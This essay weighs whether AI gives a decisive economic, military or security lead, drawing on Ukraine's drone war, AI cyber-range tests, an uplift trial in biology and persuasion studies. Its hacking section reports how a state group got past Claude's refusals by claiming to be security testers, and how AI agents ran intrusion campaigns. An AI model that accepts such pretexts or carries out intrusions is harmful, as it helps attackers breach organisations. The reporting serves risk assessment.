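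In AI research, choosing what to try next may matter more than writing code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choices were better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time by April 2026. If this result holds outside the experiment, it weakens the objection that AI can only do the routine parts of research. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI still said that AI could not yet automate AI research. The next month, Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

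Google DeepMind's October 2026 report is the best evidence so far against a large speed-up from AI. The company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and to investment in how it organised its work.

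In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could contribute a lot to each new model while models get harder to improve, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation could also have changed in the few weeks between them. But the October report used an index and counts of code changes, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

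Outside measurements have not settled the matter either. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures the length of tasks that models can complete reliably. The Next Web reports that this length now doubles about every four months, down from seven. Automated research need not be the cause of this acceleration. Models that do not reason at length improved by only six points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a new training method can more than double the pace of progress by itself.

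### What has reached the economy

American growth figures do not yet clearly show large productivity gains from AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

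The 0.3 percent is small compared with what companies are spending because most of the money goes on imports. If $7 billion of a $10 billion data centre pays for imported chips and equipment, only the other $3 billion adds to American output. The figure also covers construction rather than use, so a data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody later does anything valuable with it.

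Sales are better evidence that customers find AI useful. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Hardly any companies of this size have grown so fast. But $40 billion is only a little over a tenth of 1 percent of American GDP, and part of it comes from customers abroad. Some of the demand comes from firms that are still experimenting. Stanford HAI (2026) found that companies worldwide more than doubled their investment in AI in 2025.

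Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this. But people who expect a sudden jump do not necessarily expect to see it in GDP beforehand, since they think AI will first transform the companies that build it. Furman's estimates are, however, evidence against the claim that AI has already given the United States an economic lead that others cannot match.

### Measurements that would tell the two apart

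Over the next few years, several figures should move in different directions depending on who is right. The thresholds in the table are rough.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Would suggest a growing lead | Would suggest catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag on private tests | 6–8 months | More than a year, and rising through several releases | Under 3 months, even just after an American release |
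| Yearly rise in the top score on Epoch AI's index | 14 points | 28 or more, without faster growth in compute | 14 or fewer, while AI does most of the research |
| Speed of research at leading companies | Less than twice as fast with AI | Five times as fast, with followers far slower | Still about twice as fast when agents complete nearly all their tasks |
| American AI compute relative to China's | 5 to 1 in May 2025 | Well over 10 to 1 | Close to 1 to 1 |
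| Productivity growth | No clear effect from AI | A jump in the leading country alone | A slow rise wherever firms use AI, including cheap copies |

The second and third rows matter most for the feedback argument. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company and progress continued on its old trend, the remaining problems would be getting harder about as fast as AI was adding effort. A steeper trend would be good evidence of feedback only if compute had not also grown faster, so companies would need to publish their spending alongside their scores.

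The lag in months could be misleading if the leader speeds up. It measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so it is a poor guide to how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader suddenly begins improving five times faster. A test the next day would still show a lag of six months, but at its old pace the follower would need two and a half years to cover the ground the leader gains in the next six months.

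Secrecy could hide the change altogether. A company whose models had begun to speed up its research would have good reason to keep the best ones to itself, to stay ahead and to stop rivals from training on their answers. Chinese models might then match every model on public sale while the gap with the unreleased ones grew. Only tests of unreleased models, by CAISI or AISI for example, would show that gap.

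## Whether better AI wins wars

A seven-month lead in AI models gives a state more military power only if its forces can use it to win battles they would otherwise lose. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides the question into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that the US military use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them.

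### Many cheap weapons against a few good ones

The argument for mass uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose two forces, of A and B units, are shooting at each other, and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each unit in the first force destroys p enemy units an hour, and each unit in the second destroys q. B then shrinks by pA an hour, and A by qB. Both pA² and qB² therefore fall at the same rate, 2pqAB. The difference between them stays constant, so the side that starts with the larger value wins.

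Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a bigger force fires more shots and also has more units for the enemy to destroy. Under the linear law, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The linear law applies when a bigger force cannot use all its units at once, as in a narrow mountain pass, or when both sides fire blindly into an area, where a bigger force is also easier to hit. To match a force of 1,000, a force of 100 must be 100 times as effective per unit under the square law, but only 10 times under the linear law.

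| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Effectiveness needed to match it, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4.7 to 1 | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes how the RAND researchers apply the square law to aircraft. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, so three times as many P-51Ds would have cancelled out its advantage. The researchers think nine to one is probably about the best any side can manage against a sophisticated opponent. In their modern example, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 autonomous jets that are each nine times as lethal, and about 300 of the drones would survive.

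The new element is the low price of robotic aircraft. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so one side could buy 4.7 robots for the same money as each of the other's jets. Under Lanchester's square law, the jet would have to be 22 times as effective as a robot to match them. Under the linear law, it would need to be only 4.7 times as effective, so a jet with a nine-to-one edge would win easily.

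So the cheap force has to attack all at once to benefit from the square law. If the 950 drones arrive in two equal waves, the 300 jets destroy both and still have about 200 left. AI could make numbers decisive by getting a thousand aircraft to arrive together and divide up the targets, which human pilots would find very hard. It also removes the need to train pilots. A military could store robotic aircraft for years, like missiles, and accept losing many of them.

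However, Lanchester's equations leave out range, bases and fuel. Jets that can shoot from beyond the drones' reach take no losses until they run out of missiles. The Me 262 is also an imperfect example, because American pilots shot many of them down during take-off and landing, when the jets' speed did not help.

### Hiding and finding

Large numbers of weapons are useful only if they can find targets. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make forces harder to hide, which he thinks will make decoys and camouflage more valuable. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, who thinks hiding may become impossible.

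Burdette and colleagues disagree. They expect militaries to build the "fog of war machines" that Geist described with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019. Such software would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Like Geist, they doubt that more computing power alone would let the enemy see through the deception.

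This argument is weaker for ordinary war than for a nuclear first strike, because in ordinary war finding only some of the targets can be enough. An army that finds and destroys a third of the enemy's supply trucks can leave enemy troops at the front short of ammunition.

Near the front in Ukraine, forces have mostly been better at finding targets than at hiding from the enemy. Charles Ferguson's 2026 opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes a zone about 20 miles wide in which people often survive for only minutes. It reports that Ukraine uses AI to pick out targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, phones and hacked security cameras. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) reports that software had extended the range at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to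 about a kilometre in combat. The software could also detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but developers had to keep retraining it as the Russians changed their methods.

### Who makes the decisions

Burdette and colleagues think mission command, in which commanders set goals and subordinates decide how to meet them, will survive the adoption of AI. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other does not, and more computing power at either level does not remove that gap. They therefore expect neither a single machine in charge of an army nor swarms of drones that decide everything for themselves.

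Ukraine's military increasingly requires manufacturers to connect their drones to a shared live map of the battlefield, which gives headquarters more information. In September 2026 the defence ministry presented SPECTR, an AI system that analyses battlefield data and suggests options to commanders. But jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so more decisions have to happen on the drone itself.

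Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found no equipment that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to recognise targets. The drones appear to choose their own targets and to follow one another using painted markings. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties.

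### Attack and defence in software

A hacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws.

The reduction in flaws would have to be very large to offset an attacker's improved ability to find them. Suppose a network has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 87 percent. If AI raises the chance of finding each flaw to 20 percent but removes 90 of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one rises to 89 percent.

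Attack may also improve sooner than defence. An intelligence agency can use a new model on the day it gets access, while a defence ministry may need years to replace its old software. The tests on Chrome flaws suggest the best models are already useful to attackers. AI defences can also become targets, because an intruder who took over an AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network.

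### What AI added in Ukraine

AI guidance became valuable in Ukraine largely because of jamming. In September 2024, Scharre wrote in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people still flew most drones by remote control, and that these drones depended completely on their radio links. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the camera and the software steers the last stretch, even if the link fails. In Telegraph India's *No way without AI*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said that a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without this help.

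CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine. As a hypothetical example, if an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Even if an AI module doubled the drone's price, a 75 percent success rate would lower the cost per hit to about $1,300. Cheap software can thus produce a threshold gain on a small scale by removing the stage at which most attacks fail.

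But few drones had AI guidance at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. If every drone had flown one attack at the success rates above, the AI versions would have added about 6,000 hits, or 2 percent, to a total of roughly 300,000. By November 2025, some guidance systems were on thousands of drones, while Ukraine and Russia were each making several million drones a year.

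Ukrainian drone strikes have increased greatly since then. General Oleksandr Syrskyi said they hit 81,500 targets in November 2025 (Censor.NET, *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*). The defence ministry's monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October (UA.NEWS, *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more*, 2026).

Increased production alone could explain much of this. Ferguson reports that Ukraine expected to build ten million drones in 2026, about five times as many as in 2024. Training also became much easier, partly because of AI. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The counts come from one side in the war. Officials check them against video, but units have a reason to record every hit they can. According to Gamereactor's *Ukraine says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy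 targets*, verified strikes earn points that units can spend on new equipment.

The rise also levelled off. Strikes grew by only 2 percent between August and October, and in the first 17 days of November the daily rate was about 30 percent lower than in October. Bad weather and Russian countermeasures may each explain some of that drop.

AI has had a clearer effect far behind the front, where pilots struggle to keep a radio link. Ukraine can launch its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let them find Russian vehicles there, as the weapons analyst Nick Brown explains in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. Developers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. A rival with equally good software would find it hard to build the same system without such footage.

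Russia's most effective recent improvement to its long-range drones came mainly from faster engines rather than better AI. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of jet-powered Shahed drones and 91 percent of slower types, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. A jet-powered drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through, though the comparison is rough because the slower group included decoys.

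Neither Ukraine nor Russia needs frontier models for most of its battlefield AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, which run on small computers with about a fourteenth of the power of one high-end data-centre chip. Russia adapts open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Bondar found that American companies made 57 percent of the processors recovered from Russian drones. An American lead in frontier AI therefore does little to stop rivals from getting such weapons.

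### The war with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran in early 2026 with better AI than any other country, and US forces used Anthropic's Claude in their operations. Yet Ferguson calls the result a stalemate or a strategic victory for Iran. He blames ageing American weapons and a lack of drones. American missiles can cost millions of dollars each, and factories make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year.

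The problem is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what a defender spends to stop an attack with what the attacker spends to make it. If a defender fires two $3 million missiles at a $30,000 drone, the ratio is 200 to 1. If AI improved the aim enough that one missile would do, the ratio would still be 100 to 1, and the defender could still run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

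AI changes the cost ratio much more when it lets a cheap weapon do the job. Ukraine has built automatic gun turrets that use computer vision to track drones. In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a soldier reports that in one case about 50 rounds brought down a Russian Geran drone. Even at $50 a round, those rounds would cost $2,500, far less than the drone.

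Ferguson does not measure how much AI targeting helped American strikes, so his account cannot show whether AI failed. Faster targeting could have helped, but not enough to make up for the shortage of suitable weapons. It helps an air force decide what to bomb, but it does not produce interceptors or protect ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

He thinks the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets with tens of thousands of coordinated AI drones a day. No country has operated such a force. Ukraine uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, but mostly over a front close to its own workshops. Iran is almost three times the size of Ukraine, and the American drones would have had to come from bases or ships abroad. His broader claim that AI favours great powers is plausible if they can control large drone fleets from data centres. But great powers did badly in both wars he discusses,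 and he has to attribute this to incompetence.

### Why armies are slow to benefit

The political scientist Stephen Biddle has long argued that force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, matters more than having the newest technology. In *Military Power* (2004) he traces this to the First World War, when armies learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups and timing their advances to their own artillery fire. Armies that do this well lose far fewer people to better weapons.

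Biddle also reads the 1991 Gulf War differently from Aschenbrenner. Many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them properly into the ground, which showed where the tanks were and did not stop American shells. Iraqi units also often failed to post guards far enough forward to warn of an attack. Superior technology was devastating against an army that made these mistakes, but it might have achieved much less against a skilled one.

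Ukraine fits this view fairly well. More than 2 million recorded drone hits in 2026 have not ended the war. In June Ferguson thought Russia could no longer advance, but UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that in early December the military analyst Rob Lee described its advance as slowing. Ferguson's figures suggest attrition. Russia was losing 35,000 soldiers a month and recruiting about 29,000, a shortfall that could decide a long war, but only gradually.

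CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI with past revolutions in military affairs, which combined new technology with new military systems, new ways of fighting and changes in organisation. CSET concludes that AI seems unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs. Its argument is close to Horowitz's about aircraft carriers. Burdette and colleagues also think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises best.

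Reorganising before a war can backfire badly. In the 1950s the US Army's Pentomic scheme split each division into five "battle groups" for nuclear battlefields, but the groups were too small for long fights. According to War on the Rocks, the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions. A military that rebuilt itself around today's AI could make a similar mistake, especially if the next generation of models worked very differently.

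The United States is still slow to adopt drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks. The military increasingly uses AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, but according to GovAI's summary of the paper, physical systems such as autonomous drones will be harder to adopt. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) believe large numbers of expendable drones could help American forces defeat a bigger opponent, but they also identify several obstacles inside the Pentagon. The US Navy's first carrier drones reached low-rate production only in May 2026, almost 13 years after the X-47B first landed on a carrier. The Pentagon plans to increase drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which would still be far below Ukraine's output.

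War can make adoption much faster. In Ukraine, engineers hear directly from the soldiers using their drones, and Ferguson estimates that product cycles last only weeks. Russia began the war with a rigid military, but it has learned to let volunteers experiment in garages and then pay for mass production of whatever works at the front. The Molniya attack drone started this way. Private drone schools add new models to their courses faster than state schools and send the pilots' complaints back to the designers.

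This is a good reply to the claim that every military needs decades to absorb AI. It applies best to cheap weapons that soldiers can test in combat every day. An air force preparing for a war over Taiwan cannot test its weapons that way, and a country at peace has less reason to let small workshops bypass its procurement rules. Fast adoption also helps both sides, so neither keeps a new advantage for long if each can field a countermeasure within months.

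### How long the advantages lasted

The dates below come mostly from published reports. Soldiers may have used a weapon well before anyone wrote about it, so the delays are rough estimates.

| Advantage | How it arrived | How long before the other side adapted |
|---|---|---|
| New drone hardware | Suddenly | Weeks, according to CSIS |
| AI guidance that resists jamming | Over about a year | At most eight months between reports of Ukrainian use (March 2025) and Russian use (November 2025) |
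| AI-guided strikes far behind the front | Within months | About four months between reports on Ukraine's Hornet (May 2026) and a strike by a Russian jet-powered drone (late September 2026) |
| Jet-powered attack drones | Suddenly | Ukraine was still stopping fewer of them in late November 2026 |
| Mass production and trained operators | Gradually, over several years | Russia was still trying to catch up in late 2025 |
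| Forces reorganised around drones | Gradually | The United States had not done so by mid-2026 |

The third delay may be overestimated. Bondar had already described Russia's autonomous V2U in April 2026, so Russia may have developed AI strikes independently of the Hornet. Lee also says Russian target recognition still makes many errors, so a country can adopt a technology without matching the quality of its rival's version. Encryption may help a leader keep its software from rivals for longer than its hardware, because an enemy can examine a captured drone without being able to copy the program inside.

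The advantages from AI guidance arrived fairly quickly and lasted weeks or months, while those from factories and organisation built up slowly and lasted longer. But a few months could be enough to win a short war, such as Prussia's against Austria. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of this, because both sides developed their AI weapons during a long war and revealed them a few at a time. A state that kept a new capability secret and used it across its whole force on the first day might win before its enemy could adapt, though the capability would be untested in war.

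## How much AI adds to what small groups can do

A terrorist cell or a criminal gang may be able to use a new AI model sooner than an army can, because it has no procurement office and no officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting. Fearon predicts that such groups will gain more from AI than states will. Whether he is right depends on how much AI helps these groups, which seems to differ a great deal between hacking, biology and persuasion.

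### Lowering the bar

Suppose the skill needed for some kind of attack follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above average, about 1 in 32,000, are skilled enough to carry it out. If AI reduces the requirement to three standard deviations, about 1 in 740 people are skilled enough, or 43 times as many.

| Bar, in standard deviations above average | People in the world who clear it | Increase over the row above |
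|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,300 | |
| 4 | 250,000 | 110 times |
| 3 | 10.8 million | 43 times |
| 2 | 182 million | 17 times |

The best reason to expect a non-linear gain for small groups is that the same amount of help has a bigger effect on harder tasks, because so few people could do them before.

Almost none of the people with the necessary skill want to hurt anyone. This estimate assumes that one person in ten million would attempt a mass killing, and that such people are no more or less skilled than others. If an attack requires skill four standard deviations above the mean, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that anyone in the world has both the skill and the wish to carry it out. If it requires skill only three standard deviations above the mean, there is about one such person in the world.

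A person with expert knowledge would still need materials, money, practice in the lab or at a computer, and often helpers who can cooperate and keep a secret. The police or a supplier might also notice. If there were four such hurdles besides knowledge, and each stopped 90 percent of the experts who reached it, only 1 expert in 10,000 would get past all four.

The number of successful attackers would also rise 43-fold only if the newcomers did as well as the experts at everything else. They probably wouldn't, since a trained biologist tends to have a laboratory, colleagues and a believable reason to order supplies. If each newcomer is half as likely as an expert to clear each of the four hurdles, the number of successful attackers rises less than fourfold.

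### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1980s and 1990s, had most of what the arithmetic leaves out: thousands of followers, including science graduates it had recruited, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted mass death.

Its biological weapons programme still failed. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and several times it released what it had made, with no known deaths. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one used to vaccinate animals.

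Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its members killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where they also injured thousands. But these attacks were far smaller than the cult had planned, and the plant it built to make sarin by the ton never worked properly.

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They attributed much of its failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing and struggle to write down. The cult's strict hierarchy got its weapons programmes started and funded, but it also distorted their development and made it harder to judge honestly whether they were working.

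A good AI adviser might have caught some of Aum's technical mistakes, and many more people could have died as a result. But it could not have made Asahara promote people for competence or given the chemists practice. Detection would have been little help with or without such an adviser. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man who had reported it, and the cult stayed free for another nine months.

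One case from 30 years ago suggests that the greatest danger may come from groups that already have money, a laboratory and trained people, and lack only good advice. Such groups are rare, and a single case cannot show how much difference the advice would make.

### What AI hackers can do in tests

Hacking has fewer hurdles because the work happens on computers, many of the tools are free, and the attacker can try again after a failure. An AI can also carry out the attack itself instead of explaining to a beginner how to do it.

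AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones, an attack that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from a much harder range.

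| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Security of the network | Weak | Hardened |
| Route deliberately left open | Yes | No |
| People defending it | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding all 12 times.

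Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, a gang with $100,000 could make almost 600 attempts. If only 1 in 100 attempts on real networks succeeded, the gang would break into about six networks, at a cost of about $17,000 each.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching, and AISI had disabled some Windows defences for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though the models had no passwords.

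AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved the results, while a security team might have stopped the attacks. So the test shows that cheap, unaided AI can get through a well-built network that nobody is monitoring, but it provides little evidence about networks that people are guarding.

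Similarly, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

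The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. On short exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent for attacking networks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent. The two models scored about the same for evading detection, with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

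Small gains in reliability at each step can produce a sudden jump in how often whole attacks succeed. An attacker who succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time would complete 32 steps in a row 14 percent of the time, and raising the rate for each step to 99 percent would raise that to 72 percent. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time while its successors succeeded in every completed run.

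### What AI hackers do in practice

In the first large case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

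People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If people now do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. However, only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

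This campaign is good evidence of what AI adds for professionals but weaker evidence of what it adds for beginners, because the group was well funded and built its own system for directing the AI, though most of the hacking tools were free.

By 2026, others were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks each would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

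In one case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and does not present them as typical. They show that one person can now do this, but they don't show how many people try and fail.

The FBI published a broader warning on 13 November 2026, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*. According to the warning, ARTEX is a free program that turns a plain-language goal into a hacking campaign by sending instructions to whatever AI model the user connects. Its developer released it in July for authorised security tests, and attackers were using it by August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal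 technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

The developer took ARTEX down in October, but copies and a paid version remain available. Most attackers whose systems researchers examined used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. So they did not need the most advanced models, and blocking them from American models would not have stopped them.

The success rates are much lower than in AISI's tests. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports attempted and confirmed break-ins separately for two Chinese groups that used ARTEX.

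| Attacker | Targets | Confirmed break-ins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | At least 9 | About 4.5% |

Some victims may not know anyone broke in, so the true shares could be higher. Even a 5 percent success rate is useful to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets for little money.

South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly using ARTEX, in which they stole about 8.2 million records. That is about 13 organisations for each suspect. The arrests also show a limit of the tool, which did not keep the suspects from being caught. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* notes that ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network but works so fast that defenders may not respond in time.

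Theft and extortion on this scale were already bad enough for the FBI to begin a 90-day national defence campaign on 30 November, though none of this has been a catastrophe. Sceptics about AI hacking argue, as Epoch AI reports, that nothing terrible followed the public release of GPT-5.5, even though it matched Claude Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. This is a fair argument against predictions of immediate disaster.

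### What AI adds in a laboratory

The best public experiment on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

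Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. At growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a larger share of them than of the other group reaching each of the 22 intermediate steps except one.

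AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine work but often got specific sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range allows for a meaningful gain, but even its upper end is far below 43-fold.

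The volunteers also didn't face several of the hurdles that stopped Aum. They had a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies they needed, and they didn't have to work in secret. But they worked alone and for only about 156 hours each. A determined group could spend years on the work, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model by spotting its mistakes.

Britain's science department (DSIT) made a stronger claim in December 2025. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. Some non-experts may well have managed such work, but the trial deserves more weight on how much AI adds because it had a comparison group, in which about as many people succeeded without AI.

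Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and their developers have become more worried. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers known weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

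These judgments are a reason for caution, but they do not measure how much AI helps people do laboratory work. A company may apply stricter protections because it cannot rule out a danger. Only another trial with current models would show whether laboratory work is still the obstacle it was in 2025.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence about how much AI adds. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first such event as still to come. If major biological attacks happened once every 20 years on average and AI tripled that rate, there would still be an 86 percent chance of no attack in a given year.

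### Changing people's minds

Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford found that, in conversation, AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026).

In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported a much smaller effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

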